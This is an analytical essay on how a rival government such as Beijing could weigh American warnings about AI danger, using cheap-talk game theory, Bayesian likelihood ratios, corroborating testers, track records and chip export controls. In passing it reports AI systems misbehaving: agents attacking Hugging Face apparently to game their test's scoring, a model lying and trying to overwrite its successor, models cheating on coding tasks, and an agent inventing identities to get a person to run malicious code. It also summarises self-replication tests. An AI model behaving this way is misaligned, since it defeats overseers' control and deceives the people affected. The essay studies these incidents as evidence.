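B could also question several interested parties separately, without an institution. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two biased experts, one after the other, about a single quantity. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker does no better than by consulting the less biased one alone. Consulting both is always worthwhile when they lean in opposite directions, because an exaggeration by one hurts the other, who then has a reason to correct it. With a further round for rebuttals, the decision-maker can learn the whole truth.

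By this logic, Beijing would learn little from asking two American companies how strict AI limits should be if both want stricter limits than Beijing does. It would learn more by asking one of those companies and a chipmaker that would lose sales under strict limits.

A decision-maker can learn the whole truth more easily by asking experts about two subjects. When Congress debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups presented evidence about health while the car industry talked about jobs. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a decision-maker can learn everything from two such experts, however extreme they are, by relying on each only where it has no reason to mislead.

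Suppose B must choose how strictly to limit AI and how much to spend on cyber defence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If it knew all the facts, it would choose 0.4 for the limits and 0.7 for the spending. An American company wants the limits 0.2 stricter but has no bias about the spending. A Chinese developer that also sells security software wants the limits 0.2 looser and the spending 0.2 higher.

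B asks the developer for the right level of limits. It asks the American company only how much higher the spending should be than the limits, and adds that gap to the developer's answer to set its spending. If both tell the truth, B hears 0.4 and 0.3 and spends 0.7. If the developer said 0.3 instead to get looser limits, spending would fall to 0.6, further from the 0.9 it wants. If its loss is the sum of the squared distances from what it wants, lying raises that loss from 0.08 to 0.10. The American company has no reason to lie either, since its answer affects only the spending.

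The scheme fails if both senders care only about limits, even if they want opposite things, because B then has no second subject to ask about. Battaglini finds that with only one subject, full honesty breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that the senders make mistakes. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin show in *On the limits of communication in multidimensional cheap talk* (2007) that a severe conflict over one subject can spoil communication about another when the facts about the two are related. B must also know which way each sender leans, and the senders must know the answer to B's question. Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so the scheme suits narrower questions, such as how easily agents can break into a certain kind of network.

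### How much three reports are worth

Most corroborators of an AI warning have a simpler role. They publish a finding, and B has to decide how much it adds to earlier findings. Suppose three testers each raise an alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the testers work independently, B can multiply the ratios. Three alarms then have a combined ratio of 64 and raise B's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to about 77%.

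But if all three testers relied on the same access from the same company, they would be right or wrong together, so the second and third reports would add nothing. The ratio would stay at 4, and B's estimate would rise only to 17%.

B will often be unsure which situation it is in. The table shows how much three alarms are worth at different levels of suspicion.

| Chance that the three reports share a source | Combined likelihood ratio | A 5% prior becomes |
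|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 17% |

A one-in-ten suspicion removes more than two-thirds of the combined ratio, much as a small suspicion of bias did for a single sender.

Adding more unanimous reports can weaken the evidence. If B still sees a one-in-ten chance that the testers share a source, ten alarms out of ten have a likelihood ratio of only about 9 and raise B's estimate to 32%, less than three alarms do. Ten independent testers who each miss one danger in five would all raise the alarm only about 11% of the time, even if the danger were real, so perfect agreement suggests that they share a source. If nine raised the alarm and one didn't, B could rule out a shared source that makes every report the same, and should be far more worried.

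### The corroborators and what they affirmed

Two of the best-known corroborators, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, test models themselves. AISI is part of the British government, and companies voluntarily let it examine some models before release. METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits.

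In the International AI Safety Report, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the science. The report's advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, including China. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint statements since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", comes from inside the companies. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

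| Corroborator | Who pays | What the finding rests on | What it affirmed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 2025 tests of self-replication | British government | Tests on leading models | Models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers | They posed no credible threat of doing so yet |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Donors | OpenAI's records | About 700 agents joined the attack | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
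| International AI Safety Report 2026 | British government, which supports its secretariat | Published research | Models are improving in areas relevant to loss of control | Models at the time could not cause it, and the report recommends no specific policies |
| Chinese and Western scientists' statements | The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit organization, and Chinese host institutes | The signers' expertise | Loss of human control could be catastrophic for everyone | No support for American chip controls |
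| "Pacing the Frontier" | AI companies, which pay the signers | Signers' knowledge of their own systems | The world lacks the tools to slow AI deliberately | No call for a pause |

Most entries in the fourth column fall well short of the danger hypothesis. The scientists come closest. At their 2024 Beijing meeting, they proposed international "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Such a ban could hold while developers kept building more capable models, so even the scientists did not clearly endorse the limits that Amodei wants.

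The letter's signers asked Washington only to support work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because Washington had recently restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the text does not call for a stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, agrees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for preparation, not an immediate change of pace. He also takes it as unmistakable proof that many employees are terrified of how fast AI development may go.

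He is probably right about their fear, since their pay gives them a reason not to ask for a slowdown. But they give up very little by preparing for one, and the signers include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so no one at those two companies had to defy the leadership to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no company can risk slowing down alone. That would explain why sincere people asked for so little, but the same request would also suit a company that wanted to look responsible without slowing down.

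B also should not treat 1,324 signatures as 1,324 independent reports, because colleagues read the same internal results and talk to one another. Many thousands of employees at these companies did not sign, and B would learn more if it knew how many of them had seen the letter and refused, and why.

Several of the documents also have contributors in common. Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who have both spent years warning about AI, co-wrote a September 2026 paper with Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Pachocki and Clark had already signed the employees' letter. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is hosted by AISI, and both he and Hinton have signed statements from the Chinese-Western dialogues. A receiver that treated the paper, the letter, the report and the statements as four separate sources would be counting some of the same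 people several times. The paper does show that academics and senior company scientists can agree on a text, which has some value as evidence because the academics are free to disagree with the companies.

### Whether they form a single community

A skeptic could also argue that the corroborators would think alike even if no name appeared twice. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist. Researchers in AI safety read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often move between the companies and the bodies that test them. They also tend to share a theory of how an AI catastrophe would happen, which affects the tests they think are worth running. Three teams could use separate data and still make the same mistake if they all assumed that an agent that breaks its instructions in a test would also break them in real use.

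The best reply is that some of these people have published findings that weaken the case for alarm. AISI's self-replication study, *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), found that models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks or setting up copies that would last. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, criticized research that claims to find AI systems scheming against their developers. They compared it to the work of researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who claimed to have taught language to apes, and faulted it for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and too readily seeing human motives in machines.

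METR has also published a result that probably disappointed the companies most enthusiastic about AI. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each. The programmers expected the tools to save them time, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use them. Those tools are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but it is still good evidence that METR will publish disappointing results.

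These examples show that AISI and METR don't raise the alarm regardless of the facts, so B should set their q well below 1. The examples are weaker evidence against the influence of a shared theory, because a community can report every result honestly and still ask mostly the questions that its theory makes interesting. However, *Lessons from a Chimp* criticizes the theory itself from inside the community.

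The testers' reliance on company access could bias them in either direction. A company trying to sell a model usually wants a clean report, so a tester who raises an alarm risks losing access, which makes the alarm more credible. But Beijing may suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI now want alarming reports to support the case for limits on China. B can avoid the problem by giving more weight to findings about models that anyone can download, since no company controls access to those.

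### What a Chinese or non-aligned witness would add

Suppose B treats all the Western reports as a single alarm with a ratio of 4, which puts its estimate at 17%. Another Western report from the same sources would not change that estimate. An equally reliable and independent Chinese alarm would raise the combined ratio to 16 and B's estimate to 46%. If the Chinese testers found no danger instead, their result would cancel the Western alarm and return B's estimate to 5%.

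Some Chinese evidence is more alarming than its Western counterpart. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave each model the software to act on a computer and told it to copy itself. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The team warned about this risk and pointed out that OpenAI and Google had rated it as low in their own models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Americans find AI frightening.

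The British and Chinese results are compatible because the two teams tested different things. The Fudan models only had to start a working copy of themselves on a machine they already controlled. *RepliBench* also covered harder steps, such as obtaining a computer and keeping the copy running. The Fudan result is therefore weak evidence that a model could escape and survive in the world, but it does not depend on the word of any American company.

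The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a calmer conclusion in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested models for several dangers, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and found that none crossed its red lines, though some passed its early-warning threshold. Both Chinese studies are at least a year older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they can't show whether AI has become more dangerous since.

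The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, is the nearest thing to a Security Council for AI science. Its 40 members come from different regions and serve as individuals. By Thompson's reasoning, a warning from such a varied group should persuade outsiders more than one from a group of allies. But the panel's task is to summarize existing research without recommending policies. If most of that research comes from American companies and the people they give access to, even a diverse panel will be relying on a narrow set of evidence.

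Beijing may be in a better position to improve its own witnesses. A Chinese institute is close to Kydd's ideal messenger, since limits on AI in China would hurt the industry around it, and it can test Chinese models without asking an American company. If the institute is free to speak, its silence is also evidence. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, silence would lower B's estimate from 5% to 1.3%. But if officials suppressed half of all alarms, whether true or false, silence would lower it only to 3.4%, because the leadership would not know whether its scientists had found no danger or had been prevented from reporting one.

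## The view that the sender's track record should count

B can also check a sender's past statements against what happened. To use the discount formula, B had to guess the chance that A warns regardless of the facts (q), A's hit rate (h) and its false-alarm rate (f). A long enough record would let B estimate all three. But A knows that B is keeping a record, and this can change what A says, whether or not A is honest.

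### Building credibility and spending it

Joel Sobel, who co-developed the cheap-talk model, took up this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, the receiver deals repeatedly with a sender whose motives it doesn't know, and comes to trust a sender that keeps providing accurate and useful information. A hostile sender therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while, then exploit that trust by lying when enough is at stake.

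Intelligence services have done this deliberately. During the Second World War, the Germans took over the radio transmissions of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and at first used them to send Moscow accurate and important information. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, suggest that the aim was to keep Moscow's trust until a lie would do the most damage. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how spy agencies manage their sources, note that in models of this kind the sender typically builds trust before exploiting it.

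Ettinger and Jehiel tested a version of Sobel's game over twenty rounds. In each round, the sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and reported a 0 or 1 to the receiver, who guessed the number and then learned it. In the main version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who scored points by misleading the receiver. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

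About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth, twice the share that game theory predicts for fully rational players. Out of 100 senders, about 22 were deceivers of this kind and 20 were honest machines, so a sender who had told the truth for four rounds had a roughly even chance of lying in the fifth. But the receivers knew only that human senders lied about half the time overall. If they assumed those lies were random, they would have put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 10%. The receivers did trust too much, and the deceivers scored better than the other human senders.

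A request to limit AI for years has high stakes, so B should ask how a schemer would have behaved in earlier reports. Suppose B starts with an even chance that A is honest, then checks ten minor reports and finds them all accurate. If a schemer would have told the truth only half the time, B can now be 99.9% sure that A is honest. If a schemer would have told the truth 95% of the time, B should be only 63% sure. B should give the most weight to reports where A had a strong temptation to lie and B later found that it had told the truth.

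A schemer can also tell lies that nobody can check. In an experiment by Chloe Tergiman and Marie Claire Villeval, people who had to protect a reputation still lied, but they told fewer lies that others could detect afterwards and more that they could deny. A sender with imperfect information can also pass off a lie as an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, found that such a sender can deceive investors repeatedly without being fully found out.

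Most warnings of an AI catastrophe give no date and rest on uncertain judgement. If no catastrophe happens, a dishonest sender can say that it is still to come or that the warning was an honest mistake. A company's record of accurately reporting its models' test scores is therefore weak evidence that its warnings of catastrophe are honest.

### When an honest sender keeps quiet

A record can also mislead B because an honest sender has left something out. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but might be mistaken for someone with an agenda. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign-policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism. She might withhold her honest opinion on Cuba so that officials wouldn't discount her advice on everything else.

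The earlier example, in which B thought there was an even chance that A would warn regardless of the facts, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose B later learns whether the danger was real and revises its opinion of A.

| What A did | What B later learned | B's probability that A is unbiased (50% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | The danger was real | 47% |
| Warned | There was no danger | 9% |
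| Stayed quiet | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning slightly lowers A's reputation, because a biased sender would certainly have given it, while an unbiased one might have missed the danger. In Morris's model, a biased adviser sometimes stays quiet to look unbiased, but a warning still always lowers the adviser's reputation and silence always raises it.

An honest A that expects to advise B again therefore has a reason to suppress a true warning. Morris shows that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, no information gets through. As honest advisers warn less often, anyone who does warn looks more suspect, which discourages honest advisers further. This problem arises when the receiver thinks it knows which way a biased sender would lean, as Beijing does. Sobel's game avoids it because a hostile sender there wants only for the receiver to be wrong, so no particular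 message looks suspicious.

The effect is strongest when the current decision is relatively unimportant. A company that expected a catastrophe next year would have little reason to protect its reputation for later. Early warnings about modest dangers are the most likely to be withheld, and B would need those warnings to build up a record. A Chinese scientist who privately agreed with Amodei might keep quiet for the same reason, to avoid looking like a supporter of American policy.

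So silence should reassure B less than it first seemed. If an honest A suppresses half of its warnings, its silence lowers B's estimate of the danger only from 5% to 3%, compared with 0.6% if A always spoke up. A sender may also have no false alarms on its record because it has issued few warnings.

B's suspicion can make a biased sender tone down its claims, and it helps B learn who is biased. Morris finds that these benefits sometimes outweigh the lost warnings and sometimes don't. He also notes that reputation can enforce honesty if the adviser can later prove what she had seen, as a hashed report would let A do.

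### Why most warnings of rare dangers are false

Skeptics often point out that past prophecies of technological disaster have mostly failed. But when a danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a danger is real on 1% of occasions, and a sender catches 90% of real dangers while raising a false alarm on 10% of safe occasions. Over 1,000 occasions:

- the danger is real 10 times, and the sender warns 9 times;
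- there is no danger 990 times, and the sender warns 99 times.

Of the sender's 108 warnings, 99 are false, or 11 in every 12. Each warning still has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 8%.

American weather forecasters report a "false alarm ratio", the share of warnings that prove false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives a ratio of 74% for tornado warnings over a recent five-year period. This ratio is easy to confuse with f, the share of safe occasions on which the sender warns. In the example, f is 10% but the false alarm ratio is 92%.

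B can't learn much about the sender from the false alarm ratio alone. A useless sender that warned on all 1,000 occasions would be wrong 99% of the time, which looks little worse than the good detector's 92%. The two differ mainly in how often they stay quiet: 892 times for the good detector and never for the useless one. To judge A fairly, B would have to count the occasions when A could have raised the alarm and didn't. AI companies have such occasions. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model as low risk in three of the four areas of danger it was tracking and medium in the fourth. This shows that OpenAI doesn't sound the alarm about every product, though a company about to sell a model also has a reason to call it safe.

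Lists of ignored warnings have the opposite gap. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led America's cyber-defence agency from 2021 to 2025, recalls the signs that preceded the September 11 attacks, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Her examples show that institutions can miss good evidence. But because every one of them ended in disaster, they say nothing about how often similar signs come before nothing at all. (Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action.)

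A sender can reduce its false alarms by raising its standard for giving a warning, but it will then miss more real dangers. American tornado forecasters did this in the 2010s. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that their skill hadn't changed but they were using a higher threshold for warnings. In the example, suppose a stricter standard cuts false alarms from 10% to 2% of safe occasions and correct warnings from 90% to 60% of dangerous ones. A warning's likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 30, but the sender now misses 40% of dangers, and 77% of its warnings are still false.

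### Whether people stop listening

False alarms matter even to a sender with a good detector if they make the audience ignore the next warning. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned people that they were about to receive an electric shock, then called it off, and found that the next warning frightened them less. In one version, the warning had three stages over three minutes, and participants could take protective action at any point. Most of those who acted did so at the start of the first stage. Breznitz wanted to separate fear from behaviour, since someone who is less afraid may still take precautions.

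The strongest evidence of real harm from false alarms comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This evidence is indirect because the casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning.

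Surveys of what people did have produced mixed results. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio predicted whether they took shelter. Oddly, it didn't predict how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between the actual ratio and sheltering in the southeastern United States. People there who believed false alarms were more common were *more* likely to take shelter.

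Researchers can control the number of false alarms directly in a laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if they froze. A computer gave them a temperature forecast and advice. Participants followed the advice less when it had raised more false alarms. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference, but adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions.

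So false alarms probably do some damage, though less than the fable suggests, and repeated ones can still be serious. When evacuation sirens repeatedly went off by mistake in Carnation, Washington, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

A rival state may be less forgiving than any of these audiences. Few people think the weather service makes up tornado warnings for its own benefit, so a false alarm makes them doubt only its skill. B would also doubt A's motives. In the table above, one false alarm cut B's probability that A was unbiased from 50% to 9%. The road-salting result suggests that A could partly remedy this by giving a probability with its warning, since a claim of a 10% risk isn't refuted if nothing happens.

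### Iraq, Ukraine and how far a record should carry

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented this case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors. By that account, the analysts were sincere but inaccurate, although some of the Bush administration's public claims went beyond their findings.

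From late 2021, the United States warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. French and German officials also saw the Russian build-up but doubted that Vladimir Putin would launch a full invasion. A week before the attack, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the UN Security Council that earlier American intelligence had sometimes been wrong. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that the Americans had been right, and that his own services had expected the enormous toll of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow.

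China received the same warning. The New York Times reported the day after the invasion that American officials had spent three months showing Chinese officials intelligence about the Russian build-up and asking them to help prevent a war. The Chinese rebuffed them and, according to the Americans, passed some of the information to Moscow. Beijing has therefore dismissed at least one American warning that turned out to be true.

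A receiver that remembered only the Iraq warning would have been misled about Ukraine, but some differences between the two cases were visible at the time. The 2003 warning supported a war that the administration wanted, while the 2022 warning concerned a war that Washington was trying to prevent. The 2022 warning also described a large army that commercial satellites could photograph, and it predicted an event within weeks.

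How much an old failure should count depends on whether its cause is still present. Suppose B thinks that the process behind the Iraq claims had a q of 0.9 and that a sender without that history would have a q of 0.25. If B is certain that the old process is still at work, a new warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and barely changes a 5% estimate of danger. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that the process is still at work, the ratio is 1.6 and the estimate rises to between 7% and 8%. If B puts that chance at 10%, the ratio is 2.4 and the estimate rises to 11%.

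A sender's bias often comes from what a particular administration wants, so q may change after an election. Hit rates and false-alarm rates depend more on the agency and the subject. The agencies that tracked Russian troops so well in 2022 also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. They were good at seeing what an army was preparing to do and much worse at predicting what would follow. B should expect a similar gap in AI, where a company might describe its models' abilities accurately and still misjudge what those abilities will lead to.

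Neither case says much about Anthropic or OpenAI, which had no part in either warning. They have a record of their own.

### The record of AI warnings

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. Amodei and Clark worked there at the time. OpenAI held back the full version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

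The delay probably prevented very little harm, since two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, and no wave of misuse followed that either. The concern was therefore mistaken about GPT-2 itself, but it was right about the technology, since criminals and propagandists did take up later language models. OpenAI had also hedged, calling the staged release an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right. B should count the warning as a mild false alarm that came several years early.

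The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is harder to score. It asked every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory did, and no catastrophe followed. The letter gave no date for the risks it warned of, such as a loss of control over civilization, so the warning couldn't yet be tested and counts as neither a failed forecast nor a successful one. The conduct of one famous signatory, Elon Musk, is easier to judge, because he founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month.

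Forecasts of AI capabilities have clearer results, and many of the best known were too low. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on a set of difficult mathematics problems by mid-2022. The actual score was 50%. Outstanding forecasting records in politics and economics also carried over poorly to AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters" with such records gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

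People in the field have also overestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, people at most companies were still writing most of their code. He seems to have been too fast in at least one important case, so B should treat his timetables as somewhat too short. But a receiver that had dismissed all talk of rapid progress as marketing would have made larger mistakes.

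The best evidence for predictions about danger, as distinct from speed, is that AI systems have started to misbehave in ways that researchers described in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and five co-authors, discussed "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ten years later, apparently to learn how their test was scored, were doing something similar. Anthropic did not exist in 2016, so Amodei's warning can't have been an attempt to sell its products or protect its lead.

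The match is good but not exact. The 2016 paper gave no dates. It described several kinds of accident, and a long enough list of possible failures will include some that happen. Most of its examples were also much milder than a break-in by hundreds of agents.

Several intermediate signs had also appeared by 2025. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Anthropic's models had cheated on coding problems and that a version of OpenAI's o1 had lied and tried to overwrite the model meant to succeed it. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that humanity responded with indifference. They concede that such behaviour was rare and occurred in contrived laboratory settings, which made it easy to dismiss.

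That excuse weakened in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Easterly describes an Anthropic agent that created false identities and tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Both incidents involved real systems or real people outside the company. She adds that neither caused serious harm, which again makes them easy to dismiss.

These incidents should raise B's estimate of the danger regardless of who predicted them. Suppose B thinks there was an 80% chance of such incidents by 2026 if the danger hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7, and B's estimate rises from 5% to 12%. Separately, because Amodei and others described the problem beforehand, B should raise its estimate of their hit rate for accidents involving AI agents and give more weight to their next warning on that subject, but much less additional weight to their claims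 about China.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A record will also understate a sender's accuracy if people act on its warnings. In the earlier example, 9 of the 108 warnings were true. If precautions had prevented the harm in half of those cases, 4.5 true warnings would look false. The apparent share of false alarms would rise from 11 in 12 to 23 in 24, even though the sender was as accurate as before. Washington published its intelligence about Ukraine partly in the hope of deterring Putin. If that had worked, many Europeans would have remembered the warning as another false alarm like the one over Iraq.

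B can sometimes tell a prevented harm from a false alarm by looking for a place where nobody took the precaution, as with the copied version of GPT-2. The millennium bug is a larger example. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries also relied less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

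Such comparisons may not be possible in AI for long. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. If no worse incident follows, B won't easily know whether the pause prevented one or none was coming anyway. B could learn something from companies that kept going at full speed with similar models, but it would lose that comparison if every leading developer slowed down together.

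### The warning that comes true only once

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No sender can build a track record of correct predictions about extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct one. Anyone who checks past warnings of extinction will therefore find that they all look like false alarms.

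Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the warnings. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% probability that the risk is 10% a decade, and a 95% probability that there is no risk. If the decade passes safely, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, because a 10% risk still leaves a 90% chance of survival. B should then lower its 5% to about 4.5%. The three and a half years since the 2023 statement justify an even smaller reduction, so they are far from proof that the warnings were false alarms.

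Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a near miss is unlikely, because a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They expect any disaster that people survive to come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame human misuse, or argue that a smarter AI would have avoided the mistake. If they are right, the absence of a near miss is not reassuring. But a skeptical state has reason to be wary of this argument, since it dismisses one of the few observations that could count against their theory.

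Amodei's version is easier to check against events, because he expects worse repeats of incidents that have already happened. He fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means by September 2027. But he said only that this *could* happen, so a year without such a takeover wouldn't clearly prove him wrong.

B could get better evidence by asking A for dated predictions about lesser events, with a probability for each. They might concern how long AI agents can work unsupervised in a sealed test, or how often they break a stated rule that gets in the way of their task. Suppose A gives ten such events a 70% chance each, B gives them 30%, and seven occur. If the events are independent, the result favours A's probabilities over B's by about 30 to 1. B would then have good reason to trust A's next forecast of how AI agents will behave, but it would still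 have to judge for itself whether that behaviour leads to a catastrophe.

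## Whether the restrictions adopted so far show sincere alarm

Beijing can also look at what Americans have done. Since 2022 Washington has restricted chip sales to China, briefly cut foreigners off from two AI models and signed a safety accord with the leading companies. The companies have paused training and held back a model, and a few researchers have quit. Nearly all of these acts were costly to someone. But by the condition derived earlier, an act shows alarm only if its net cost would have deterred a schemer.

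B also has to ask what the actor feared. A government that sincerely fears the Chinese army may restrict AI as firmly as one that fears losing control of the technology. Fear of China is no evidence for the danger hypothesis, and fear of hackers is only weak evidence for it.

### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and closed some loopholes a year later. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the target as chips "critical for military advantage". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to the language of AI safety. According to the same firm's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that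 accepted certain safety and security measures. But the US government never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it.

The controls reduced American chipmakers' sales and Chinese developers' access to computing power, and they extended American AI developers' lead. Nvidia's losses were little sacrifice for the American government, and a government that wanted only the lead would have imposed the same controls.

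In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened controls on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each licence application separately instead of refusing by default. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay chips for American customers, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive. The rule also sets conditions to prevent military use and unauthorized remote access. Its stated aim is to maintain American "technological superiority".

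A government that feared an AI catastrophe could have sold the chips in return for safety commitments from the buyers. The conditions of sale don't cover how safely a buyer trains its models, so the sales are some evidence against sincere alarm. They are also hard to reconcile with the Chinese charge that Washington wants to stop China's AI development whatever the consequences.

On 16 November the bureau tightened the controls again, this time on the American chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to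 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, so it does single out AI developers.

An alarmed government might limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, but so would one that wanted to win the AI race. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as the latest step toward that limit. The timing suggests other motives too. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Trump was also about to meet Xi, and he often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings.

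An alarmed government might not even want the controls. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race for a technology that could cause a disaster for both sides. If the laggard is far behind, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, the risk of disaster is lower when the laggard stays behind than when it catches up. But if they are bitter enemies and the laggard is close, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning, and the risk falls once it catches up. An alarmed US government would therefore want to know whether its controls put China out of the race or only kept it a few months behind.

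### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

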